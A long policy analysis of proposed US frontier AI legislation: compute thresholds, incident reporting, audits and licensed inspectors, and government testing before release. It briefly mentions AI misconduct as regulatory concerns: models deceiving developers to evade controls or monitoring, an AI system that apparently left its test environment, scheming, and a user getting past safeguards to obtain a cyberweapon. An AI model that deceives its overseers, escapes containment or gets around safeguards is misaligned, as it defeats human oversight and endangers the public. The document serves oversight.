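Threefold is near the low end of current estimates. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gets about that rate by comparing the prices of open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the rate directly from pairs of models. Its median is about tenfold, but its individual results range from 2 to 400, and it calls the method "quite unreliable". The highest estimate, about sixtyfold, comes from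 *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, which tracks the model that reaches each level of ability with the least computing. *The Closing Window* (August 2026) puts the range at 3 to 60.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Operations needed after two years for what now takes 10^26 |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 |
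| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 |

Small developers may benefit from these gains more slowly than the averages suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two innovations that help more as models get bigger. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the gain to better training data, and warns that changing some assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold.

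Even at threefold, the act would cover the strongest new models for some time. The largest training runs have probably already passed 10^26 operations, and the computing used to train such models has grown about fivefold a year. The models the act missed would mostly come from followers and match the best models of a year or two earlier. But a model that can help someone make a pathogen does not become safer when a better one comes out, and by then many more companies could train one like it. Developers can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer on each question, and the threshold does not count that computing.

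The one-way rule does protect small companies from an agency that keeps expanding its own authority. King thinks this protection doesn't justify the gap the rule leaves, and wants the Under Secretary to be able to move the threshold in either direction. He would also cover any model that scored high enough on tests of dangerous abilities. But a developer can usually measure a model's abilities only after training, whereas it can estimate its computing beforehand, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a LawAI paper, explains. Using both the threshold and the tests would give companies early warning in most cases and still cover an unusually efficient model that fell below the threshold.

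The section on thresholds also has a drafting error. It refers to "subsection (l)" of the definitions, although the definitions are numbered. A court would probably take this to mean the twelfth definition, "frontier model", because l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet, but the sponsors should correct it.

### Asking Congress first

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill also starts with a threshold of 10^26 operations but has a different process for changing it. The Secretary of Energy could propose any new definition of an "advanced artificial intelligence system", including one with a higher or lower threshold or one not based on computing. Under the text on the U.S. Congress website, the new definition would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

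A joint resolution of this kind has to pass the same way as a bill, and the Hawley-Blumenthal text provides no faster procedure. The Secretary can already send Congress a suggested amendment to any law, so the provision would give the department little new power. Its main benefit is that Congress would receive a finished definition backed by an agency's reasoning.

Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, agencies send ordinary rules to Congress, and the rules stand unless Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval. A new definition from the Department of Energy would instead fail if Congress did nothing. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* interprets the clause as lawmakers reserving the right to decide when to change the threshold. That makes sense for a bill with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, since a new definition could expose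 many more companies to that fine. But if Congress was busy or divided, the threshold would stay at 10^26 while the computing needed for a dangerous model kept falling.

### Whether 180 days is enough

In July 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom accounting scandals, Congress gave the SEC 180 days to write rules on the independence of company auditors, similar to those the Under Secretary would have to write for AI inspectors. The SEC adopted its rules in January 2003, days before the deadline, but it had regulated auditors for decades and already employed about 3,000 people.

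Newer subjects have taken longer. In 2022 Congress gave CISA three and a half years to require reports of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and the agency missed the final deadline in October 2025. Commerce has also been slow on AI. After President Biden's order of October 2023, the department took until September 2024 to propose regular reporting by developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It had not finished the rule when President Trump cancelled the order in January 2025. The LawAI paper puts the usual time for a regulation at several months to several years, and White House review typically adds several months for important rules.

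The Under Secretary would start from nothing. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the deadline would be easier to meet if the bill made more use of Commerce's existing AI centre. At least one of the three sets of rules would very probably be late.

Delay in writing the licensing rules would do the most damage. The largest developers would not have to hire an inspector until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on work, so each month of delay would postpone the inspections by a month. Americans for Responsible Innovation expects the market for inspectors to take years to develop. Congress could limit the damage by writing temporary licensing standards into the act, to apply until the Under Secretary replaced them.

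### How much to leave to the agency

King argues that Congress should not put today's technical standards into law because they will soon be outdated, and might regulate the wrong thing if the danger shifts from models to the products companies build with them. An agency can also hire specialists and change a rule without waiting for Congress. Bullock, writing about the June draft, considers federal rulemaking a major advantage over the state laws because Commerce has long experience of running complicated programmes.

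An agency that has the power to update a rule may still not do so in time. In the 1990s, export regulations defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could perform per second. Ordinary computers soon became fast enough to meet that definition, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. The LawAI paper adds that the measure itself later became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

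Rules also depend on the people who write them. Bullock doubts that Commerce would make this work a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed sceptical of AI safety concerns. A weak rule on safety plans could satisfy the statute and change very little. A later administration could strengthen it, but developers would then face different requirements after each election. Changes would be slow because each requires another round of notice and comment, but a statute is considerably more stable. It is also harder to challenge in court, and voters can hold members of Congress responsible for it.

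The FRONTIER Act's division of decisions between Congress and the agency is mostly sensible. Elected members should decide how much risk the public should accept, because that is a political choice, while the contents of a good biological-weapons test will change too often to be fixed in a statute. The threshold is the main exception. Congress has good reason to choose the starting number, but the right number depends on technical facts that change every year.

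A limited power to lower the threshold would fix most of the problem. Congress could, for instance, let the Under Secretary lower it to 10^25 operations, but no further without a new law. That would keep the act up to date for about two years if the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, or for about one year if it falls tenfold. Smaller companies would know the lowest possible threshold in advance, and Congress could still cancel any reduction under the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate vote on disapproval without the usual 60-vote requirement.

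## Reports, audits and licensed inspectors

The FRONTIER Act would mostly require developers to publish or report what they know about their models' dangers, and it would require the bigger ones to let outsiders check. It would not make developers get approval before releasing a model. Section 4 of the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers the reports and a yearly audit, and section 5 covers the licensed inspectors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations (IVOs).

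### What developers would publish

A large developer would have to publish its safety plan, or "frontier AI framework", and comply with it. The company's own promises would therefore become federal obligations. If a company promised in its plan to finish testing for biological dangers before any release, and released a model before then, the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each day the breach lasted.

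The company could change the plan, but it would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days after making it. A developer falling behind a rival could therefore publish a weaker plan, release its model and justify the change a few weeks later, as long as the new plan still met the Under Secretary's minimum requirements.

Every frontier developer would publish a report with a new or substantially modified model. Much of the report would be routine, such as the model's languages and intended uses. The important part is the results of any catastrophic risk assessment the developer carried out under its framework. But developers in the lowest tier would not need a framework, so a small company that had assessed nothing could leave that part almost empty.

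A developer could not knowingly make a false or misleading statement in a release report, though it would have a defence if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. It could black out trade secrets, security details and anything that would endanger the public, but it would have to explain each redaction and send the Under Secretary a complete copy. If a customer received the model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, the developer could give the report to the Under Secretary and publish it later.

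### Registration and internal use

Starting a year after enactment, a large developer would have to file a registration statement and pay a fee to develop, release or run a frontier model. The statement would list the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts for official questions. A privately held company would name everyone who had owned 5 percent or more at any time in the past five years. A listed company would name only an owner with at least 50 percent, so most would name nobody. The bill gives the Under Secretary no grounds to refuse a properly completed statement, so registration is not a licence. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, which is small for companies of this size.

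Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The release reports are due only when outsiders get access to a model, so they would miss these risks. A model that acted against its developer could do serious damage before its release.

Section 4 would entitle the Under Secretary only to a summary, though, not to the full assessment behind it. The summary would have to cover risks but not practices, so a company that saw no catastrophic risk in letting AI agents design its next model could satisfy the bill without mentioning that it did so.

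In October, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making companies disclose to the government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026). The information would help officials judge how quickly more capable models might arrive and how much of a new model's code no human has checked.

Companies would probably resist, because the way a laboratory automates its research is among its most valuable secrets. Confidential filing would address most of that objection. Deciding what companies should measure would be harder. If engineers use AI for almost everything, officials would learn little from a company's report that it uses AI. They would learn more from the share of experiments that AI agents plan and run without human review, and Congress could add a figure like that to the quarterly summaries.

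### Incident reports

All frontier developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency.

The June draft gave companies 15 days to report ordinary incidents. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that this matched California's law, while legislators in New York and Illinois chose 72 hours. Fifteen days is too long if someone has stolen a model, because a thief could copy it and pass it on within hours. A company may know very little after 72 hours, but the bill would let it amend its report later.

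The bill counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer or a user loses control of a model.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

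The sponsors added the last kind after June. The first has no minimum severity, so a developer would have to report an engineer who opened a file of weights without permission, even if the engineer copied nothing. But the developer might not have to report some much more worrying events. Suppose a user gets around a model's safeguards and obtains a working cyberweapon, as David Sacks said a tester had done with Anthropic's Fable 5. The developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report, because the weights are safe, the model has done what the user asked, and there is no harm until someone uses the weapon.

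"Loss of control" is the vaguest term, and the bill does not define it. According to Capitol Releases, one supporter of the bill cited an AI system that left its developer's test environment as a reason for incident reporting. That case would very probably count as loss of control. It is less clear whether an agent that ignored an instruction to stop and finished its task a minute later would count.

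The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on a different AI framework, compares this problem to one with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Four years after Congress passed that law, the definition of a reportable incident was still unsettled. The law has the same 72-hour limit as the FRONTIER Act, but the limit has little effect until companies know which incidents it covers.

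The comparison is only partly fair, because Congress left the details of the cyber definition to CISA, and companies had no duty to report until CISA finished its rule. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered an estimated 316,000 organisations, many of which complained that it was too broad. The FRONTIER Act puts its definition in the statute and would cover only a handful of companies. Reporting could therefore start as soon as the Under Secretary opened a channel for it, which she would have to do within 180 days.

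The drawback is that she would have no clear power to fix the definition if it proved flawed. She could specify what information a report must contain, but not add new kinds of incident. Congress could let her add them by regulation and keep the four kinds in the statute as a minimum. Rep. Trahan's November revision would also change which incidents developers have to report.

The 24-hour rule for imminent danger also needs correcting. The bill requires a report to the Under Secretary within 72 hours "except as provided" in the paragraph on imminent danger, and that paragraph mentions only law enforcement. A company could therefore argue that it need not tell the Under Secretary about the most dangerous incidents. The sponsors probably do not want this, and a sentence requiring both reports would prevent it.

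Congress would hear about incidents only through a yearly report from the Under Secretary, starting in January 2028, with the details anonymised. Rep. Moran, the co-sponsor of the Homeland Security shutdown bill, has proposed an AI Incident Reporting Act that would inform lawmakers sooner. Companies would have seven days to notify the Commerce Department, which would have to tell Congress about the most serious threats within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS. The threats he lists include attempts by a model to evade human oversight. The seven-day limit is looser than the FRONTIER Act's.

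Members of the public, presumably including a developer's employees, could also report incidents under the FRONTIER Act. Employees are the most likely to know if the company has concealed something. But the Under Secretary would not have to review reports from the public, only those from developers. The June draft prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes, but the July text does not. An engineer who reported an employer would have to rely on other laws for protection, and few of those cover AI safety.

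### The audit and the assessment

The auditor would check each year whether a company had followed its own framework, while the IVO could judge whether the company's testing was adequate. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test for biological dangers for a week before each release. If it did so every time, the auditor would find that it had complied, but the IVO could conclude from the same tests that a week was too short to find out what the model could do.

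| | Annual audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the company follow its own framework? | Do its safeguards keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level? |
| Companies | Large and very large developers | Very large developers |
| Reviewer | Any competent and independent third party | An organisation with a federal licence |
| Frequency | Every year | At least every six months |
| When the government gets the report | Up to 30 days after the company | At the same time as the company |
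| Reviewer's liability for a catastrophe | Ordinary law | Almost none |

Under the June draft, a licensed IVO would have done both jobs for every large developer every six months. The July version is cheaper for middle-tier companies, but a company in that tier with a weak plan could pass every audit just by following the plan.

The first audits would probably reveal little. A large developer would have a year after enactment both to publish its framework and to hire an auditor to check compliance with it. If the developer published just before the deadline, the auditor would have almost no conduct to examine.

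### One assessment, day by day

Suppose an IVO finishes its assessment of a very large developer on 1 March. The report finds that any of several employees could copy the company's model weights alone, and recommends that two people approve each copy. The process would then run as follows:

1. On 1 March, the IVO sends its full report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. By 15 March, the company tells the IVO in writing what it has done, or intends to do, about the recommendation.
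3. By 22 March, the IVO gives the company a signed opinion on whether those steps are adequate.
4. By 31 March, the company sends the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. By the same date it must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Sending the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time prevents the company from hiding bad findings, though an IVO could still show it a draft beforehand. The deadlines are also short enough that the Under Secretary would know within a month whether the company had accepted the criticism.

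The Under Secretary might not be able to make the company follow the IVO's recommendations. The company must describe how it will respond, but section 5 does not expressly require it to carry them out, and the penalties apply to missed reports, denied access and false statements. If the company rejected two-person approval because it would slow its engineers too much, it would have broken no explicit duty, even if the IVO called that response inadequate. The Under Secretary could try to require action through her licensing rules, which must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action", but a company could argue that the phrase refers to the IVOs.

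If the IVO thought the weakness posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce for a possible emergency order. Many serious weaknesses would not pose such a risk, but Congress could cover them by requiring companies either to carry out a recommendation or to persuade the Under Secretary that another measure would work as well.

Public pressure might help in the meantime, since investors and customers could read that an inspector considered a company's safeguards inadequate. Redactions could weaken this effect. A company could redact material only where reasonably necessary, for reasons such as trade secrets, security or privacy, and would have to describe what it redacted. If federal or state attorneys general thought it had redacted too much, they could ask the Under Secretary to review the redactions, and she would have 30 days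 to decide.

AI companies can change their models considerably in six months, so the bill provides for reviews between the regular ones. If an IVO learned something that invalidated an earlier favourable finding, it would have seven days to submit a supplemental report, and the exchange of responses would take at most 21 days instead of 30. The Under Secretary could also demand an extra assessment at any time to check an earlier result, see whether the company had made promised changes, or follow up an incident. She would need a reason, but not permission from a court or evidence that the company had broken the law.

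A company that refused to hire an IVO, or denied it access, would face the same maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million. That is more than a fifth of the average annual revenue of a developer that had just entered the top tier, with revenue of $5 billion over three years. But the maximum penalty for filing a report a week late would be only $7 million, which a company might accept to keep bad news quiet until after a product launch.

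### Licences and lawsuits

To get a licence, an IVO would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications, and how it would keep up with changes in AI. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate. She could appoint panels of experts on particular dangers to advise her, which is sensible because an organisation that is good at assessing biological risks may know little about cyberattacks. The bill also lets an IVO subcontract work to specialists, but the IVO remains responsible for the result.

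The bill also lists findings that would require her to revoke a licence. They include a misleading plan, a loss of independence, obsolete methods, and a failure to keep risk acceptable in a model that the IVO had verified. In the last case, an IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the company did not carry out. That exception is fair, but it gives IVOs a reason to recommend too much. An IVO that listed 200 possible weaknesses would be better protected than one that picked out the five most important, but its list would be less useful to the company and the government.

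Revocation would matter a great deal because hardly anyone could sue an IVO after a catastrophe. An IVO that was licensed when it assessed a model would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims over losses from a catastrophic risk in that model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by "willful misconduct". The bill takes its definition from a 2005 law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. Even extreme carelessness would not meet it. A victim would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the IVO had intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious and very large risk.

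If a model helped criminals cause $2 billion of damage to power stations, the owners could not recover anything from an IVO that had approved the model's safeguards, no matter what the IVO had done wrong. They could still sue the developer, which gets no immunity under the bill.

The case for immunity is that there might be no IVOs without it. An organisation with 50 employees could not pay for a billion-dollar disaster and might not find an insurer willing to cover one. Fear of lawsuits could also make an inspector write vague reports. These are good reasons to limit what an IVO could owe, but Congress could do that without removing nearly all liability. For example, it could allow claims for gross negligence up to a fixed multiple of the IVO's fee, a risk an insurer could price.

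Oddly, the immunity does not cover the annual auditors. They would have the easier job of checking whether a company kept its promises, but would face ordinary lawsuits if they did it badly.

The penalties for IVOs also have a gap, because the bill forbids them to lie in their reports but sets no fine for doing so. The Under Secretary could revoke an IVO's licence, and prosecutors could use the general federal law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Neither would do much about an honest inspector that was too lenient.

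### Who picks the inspector

Under the July text, a very large developer would choose its own IVO and presumably pay it. An IVO that depends on the developer's fees has a reason to be lenient, because the developer can hire another IVO for the next assessment. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, and more than half of that was for work other than the audit.

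The bill contains some protection against this. The Under Secretary would write rules on conflicts of interest, and the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent. An inspector that approved an unsafe model could also lose its licence, and with it all its clients. But the bill expressly bars only annual auditors from accepting payment that depends on the result. The Under Secretary would need to extend that ban to IVOs through her rules.

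Supporters of the July bill expect competition to raise standards. One, in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Competition would probably lead IVOs to develop better tests. But if companies choose their inspectors, IVOs will also compete to please those companies, and the immunity makes IVOs less accountable for outcomes than the statement implies.

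Trahan's November revision would have the government assign the evaluators instead. She first released only a section-by-section summary, according to Targeted News Service.

There is good evidence that this kind of change can work. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. From 2009 to 2011, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues ran an experiment with the state's environmental regulator. For about half of 473 factories, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories cut pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so assigning auditors at random may account for only part of the improvement. Smoke measurements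 are also much easier to repeat than judgements about the probability of a catastrophe.

Congress has considered this kind of assignment before, for credit rating agencies. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board to assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law instead told the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC never adopted it.

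Assigning inspectors would also give officials a new way to favour or punish a company. An administration that disliked a developer could send it the harshest inspector, and the government's treatment of Anthropic in June would give developers some reason to worry about this. Choosing at random from the qualified IVOs would remove most of that discretion, but it requires a reasonable number of them, and in the first years there may be only two or three. With so few, the government and the companies might both have no real choice of inspector.

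On balance, having the government assign inspectors seems better than letting developers choose them. Who pays the inspectors may matter most, since an inspector paid a fixed fee from a common fund would lose nothing by reporting bad news. Congress could set up such a fund even if developers kept some choice over their inspector.

### Sharing company secrets

Industry, civil society and labour groups were among the opponents of the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies complain in particular about the auditing and data-sharing requirements.

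The complaint about auditing has some merit for the biggest companies. A very large developer would have a yearly audit of compliance with its framework and at least two IVO assessments a year. The company's report to the government after each assessment must include the IVO's view on compliance, so two sets of outsiders would check the same promises. The Under Secretary could reduce the duplication by allowing one organisation to do both jobs, or Congress could accept the IVO's finding in place of the audit.

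Data-sharing is the more serious concern. IVOs would be entitled to unredacted records and access to the company's staff and systems, so a foreign intelligence service that could not get into a developer's network might try its inspector's. The developer could impose reasonable security measures, but only if they were narrowly tailored to protect its secrets. The bill specifically allows a company to require annual auditors to read documents on its premises and to restrict their note-taking. It would make sense to allow the same for IVOs when the material includes model weights or details of dangerous abilities. If security measures limited what an IVO could examine, its report would have to describe the limits, so the Under Secretary would find out if a company used security as an excuse to restrict an inspection.

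Assessment reports would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, the federal law that lets anyone request government records. Incident reports and quarterly summaries would have no express exemption, but officials could withhold much of their content under the act's existing exceptions for trade secrets and confidential business information.

The bill protects reports less well once states receive them. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, but the bill is unclear about whether they would get complete or redacted assessments. Its exemption also covers only the federal public-records law, so a journalist or competitor could request a state's copy under that state's own law. Some state laws would protect the contents and others might not. Congress could solve this by extending the exemption to copies held by states, and attorneys general could still use the reports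 in enforcement.

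## Government testing before release

The FRONTIER Act would have private inspectors assess the biggest developers, while several other proposals would have a federal agency test each new model. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology thinks federal testing could be faster and more independent than building a private inspection industry from nothing. She argues that private assessors are useful when there are too many products for the government to check, but only about five companies build frontier models.

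The proposals differ on whether a company must take part, and on whether a bad result would stop the release.

### Voluntary testing

The weakest proposals would let companies refuse testing. A bill from Sen. Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, would write Commerce's testing centre into law and have it develop voluntary testing standards, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The House Science Committee's text is similar, and Trump's June order already provides for a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

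Five leading developers have testing agreements with the Commerce Department, so companies will often accept testing. They get help from people with access to classified information and can tell customers that the government has examined the model. But a developer has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result or when a rival is about to release a better model.

### Mandatory testing without a veto

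The framework OpenAI published in June 2026, which Khan's paper comments on, would require the most capable models to be evaluated by Commerce's centre before public release, once the centre had enough staff and expertise. The centre would test each model's dangerous abilities and its safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not approve or block a release. The company would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and its response to them.

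A company that ignored a warning would have to do so in public, and people harmed later could cite the warning in court. Khan thinks this would work for most risks but would be weak against catastrophes, because a later lawsuit can't undo them. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that federal testing can shift safety work "toward preventing harm before it occurs", but under OpenAI's design, a test would prevent harm only if the developer chose to act on the result.

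Under the framework, Congress would also set a time limit for each evaluation. If the centre missed the limit because it lacked staff or hardware, the company could release the model without penalty.

Sen. Mark Warner's July bill, which PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* lists as S. 5061, would also require companies to take part. The bill's text, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would require a developer to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. The NSA would then share "voluntary security guidance", which the developer could ignore. Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) described this as mandatory government testing, though "mandatory access" is a closer description.

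The bill's best idea is to let operators of critical infrastructure use the NSA's test environment before a model's release. A power company could find out whether the new model can break into its control systems, then fix any weaknesses before criminals get the model.

The minimum penalty would be $100,000 a day. Before going to court, the Attorney General would have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. The fine would run for each day the model was available without the NSA's guidance. This is a flaw, because a developer that missed the deadline, then provided access but left the model on the market, could keep paying until the NSA wrote the guidance.

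Warner's September bill, which Cruz blocked, was stronger, with 45 days of access and enforceable standards.

### How many teams the agency would need

Khan points out that OpenAI's requirement would bind only as far as the centre's capacity allowed. If companies release *N* major models a year and each test occupies one team for *T* weeks, the average number of teams at work is:

*a = N × T / 52*

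Anthropic released new models on six dates in 2025, and the industry's pace seems to have risen since. Five companies releasing at Anthropic's 2025 rate would produce 30 models a year. If each test took four weeks, the average number of tests running at once, *a*, would be 30 × 4 / 52, or about 2.3. Three teams could handle them if the releases were evenly spaced.

In practice, some weeks would bring several models and others none. Suppose that models arrive at random and the law allows four weeks, exactly as long as a test takes. Any model that arrived when every team was busy would then miss its test. Telephone engineers have used a formula for this problem since 1917, to work out how often callers find all the lines engaged. With *k* teams, the share of models that miss out is:

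*(aᵏ / k!) ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᵏ/k!)*

With three teams, about 26 percent of models would go on sale without a completed test. Six teams would cut the share to about 2 percent.

| Major releases a year | Teams for a 4-week test, even spacing | Teams for a 4-week test, random arrivals | Teams for an 8-week test, even spacing | Teams for an 8-week test, random arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
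| 30 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 |
| 60 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 14 |

The columns for random arrivals give the number of teams needed to test at least 95 percent of models in time.

If each team had ten people to cover hacking, biology and the other main dangers, six teams would need 60 people. The centre's current budget would pay for about 40. Even if all 40 worked only on testing, roughly one model in eight would go untested. The $100 million in the June draft would pay for far more than six teams, if the centre could hire the staff.

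The assumption that models arrive at random times may be too optimistic. Companies often release a model soon after a rival does, and a company that wanted to avoid a test could submit its model when it knew the centre was busy. But companies could also tell the centre their release dates months ahead, which would let it plan.

Khan suggests giving the agency a limited extension when it runs late, which would probably be enough for three teams to catch up after most busy periods. An extension would also give companies that dislike testing a reason to want Congress to fund the centre properly, because they would have to wait longer when it ran late. With automatic release, those companies would benefit from the centre having a small budget.

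### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would make release conditional on taking part. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, and every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to participate. On request, according to the text before the U.S. Congress, developers would have to hand over any materials the programme needed, which could include:

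- the model's code and weights
- the data used to train it
- the software that runs it
- details of its design and training

These duties would start when a company took steps to begin a training run. The department could therefore examine a model that a company used only internally. The duties would also apply to anyone who "substantially modifies" such a model, so a start-up that heavily retrained a large open model could have the same obligations as the company that built it.

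Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the company, including by publishing the weights. The fine for breaking either rule would be at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit, whereas the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day.

The programme would estimate how likely each model was to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these include loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary or terrorist group, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", in which a model deceives the people in charge of it. They also include significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets.

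Teams with skills comparable to those of sophisticated attackers would try to bypass each model's safeguards. Outside experts would run their own classified assessments where feasible. The department would then give the developer a formal report on the risks it had found and recommend ways to contain them.

Some of the definitions are too broad to test. The definition of a loss-of-control scenario covers a model that "behaves contrary to its instruction", which arguably includes a chatbot that writes 300 words when asked for 200. A laboratory also can't measure a model's effect on the labour market, because that depends on how employers use the model. The department would probably concentrate on weapons and infrastructure, where its laboratories are strongest.

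A company could release a model that failed every test. If the testers found that a model could help a terrorist group make nerve gas, they would put this in the report and recommend safeguards, but the company would have met its duties by cooperating and could release the model the next day.

A company might not have to wait for the report before releasing its model, because the bill doesn't define "participate" and sets no time limit for a test. The company could argue that it was participating once it had handed over everything the department wanted. The department could reply that a company that releases a model halfway through a test is no longer participating. If a court agreed with the department, officials could delay a release for as long as they kept testing, which would give them a veto that the bill doesn't mention.

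The ban on deployment could also apply when there was no programme to join. It would take effect on enactment, up to 90 days before the programme existed. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, but the ban and the fines have no expiry date. A court would probably not punish a company for failing to join a programme that didn't exist, but with a minimum fine of $1 million a day, companies would want Congress to make this explicit.

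Chemical Facility Security News' *S 2938 Introduced* (2025) notes that the bill provides no new funding. It calls the programme a "de facto regulatory scheme" because of the penalty for withholding information, and predicts that the programme would become active regulation.

The sponsors seem to want permanent oversight. The recommended plan for it, due 360 days after enactment, would have to cover standards, certification and licensing, propose automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing, and suggest any new office, agency or funding it would need. The department would update the plan every year. If the programme took the full 90 days to start, the first version would draw on at most nine months of testing, so later versions would probably be more useful.

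In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough", as Solender reported. They wanted a vote on the bill they had introduced a year earlier. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess that lasted until after the election. At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley again called for new AI rules and promoted a separate, forthcoming bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) noted that his position put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

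### Approval before release

Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, NIST would write enforceable standards for systems that could cause catastrophic harm. No covered model should be released until an independent audit confirms that it meets them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The government and outside experts would also test models continuously.

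A committee aide told Roll Call that testing whether a model can design a biological or nuclear weapon might need national security expertise. Outside testers, the aide said, might be better at finding out whether AI agents deceive their operators or escape a test environment.

Cantwell published the framework on 7 October without any bill text. The aide said enforcement was still undecided and could include civil or criminal penalties. A bill would also have to settle who chooses the auditors and how long they can take. Earlier in the year Cantwell had co-sponsored Young's bill on voluntary testing, so her position has hardened. Roll Call noted that she could return as chair of the Commerce Committee if Democrats won the Senate, which they did in November. As chair, she could give the framework a hearing.

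She was not part of the talks on Senate Republican leader John Thune's bill. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The talks had stalled by the end of September.

Anthropic (2026) has proposed something between Cantwell's approach and OpenAI's. Developers would test their own models, an independent evaluator would review the results, and a government agency would check the record. As one option, the agency could bar a company from releasing further models if an evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards. Anthropic would like a government agency to eventually do the evaluations itself.

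Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance. The proposal exempts developers that earn no more than $500 million a year from AI and spend no more than $1 billion a year on AI research. This protects small start-ups, but the rules would still raise costs for a company just starting to compete with Anthropic.

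### Delay

A wait of several weeks is expensive for a company whose rivals release new models every few months. It can also harm the public by delaying models that help defenders find and repair software flaws. Johnson made a broader version of this complaint when he said Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules.

Supporters can reply that developers already spend weeks testing a model before release, and the government could run its tests at the same time. A fixed deadline for the government's tests would also limit any delay. A deadline matters most for the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, because a slow test could otherwise hold up a release indefinitely.

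### Theft

An agency that held the weights of every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies. In 2020, Russian hackers got into networks at the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments through a compromised update to SolarWinds software. The NSA also lost control of some of its hacking tools, and in 2017 attackers used one of them in the WannaCry outbreak, which disrupted British hospitals.

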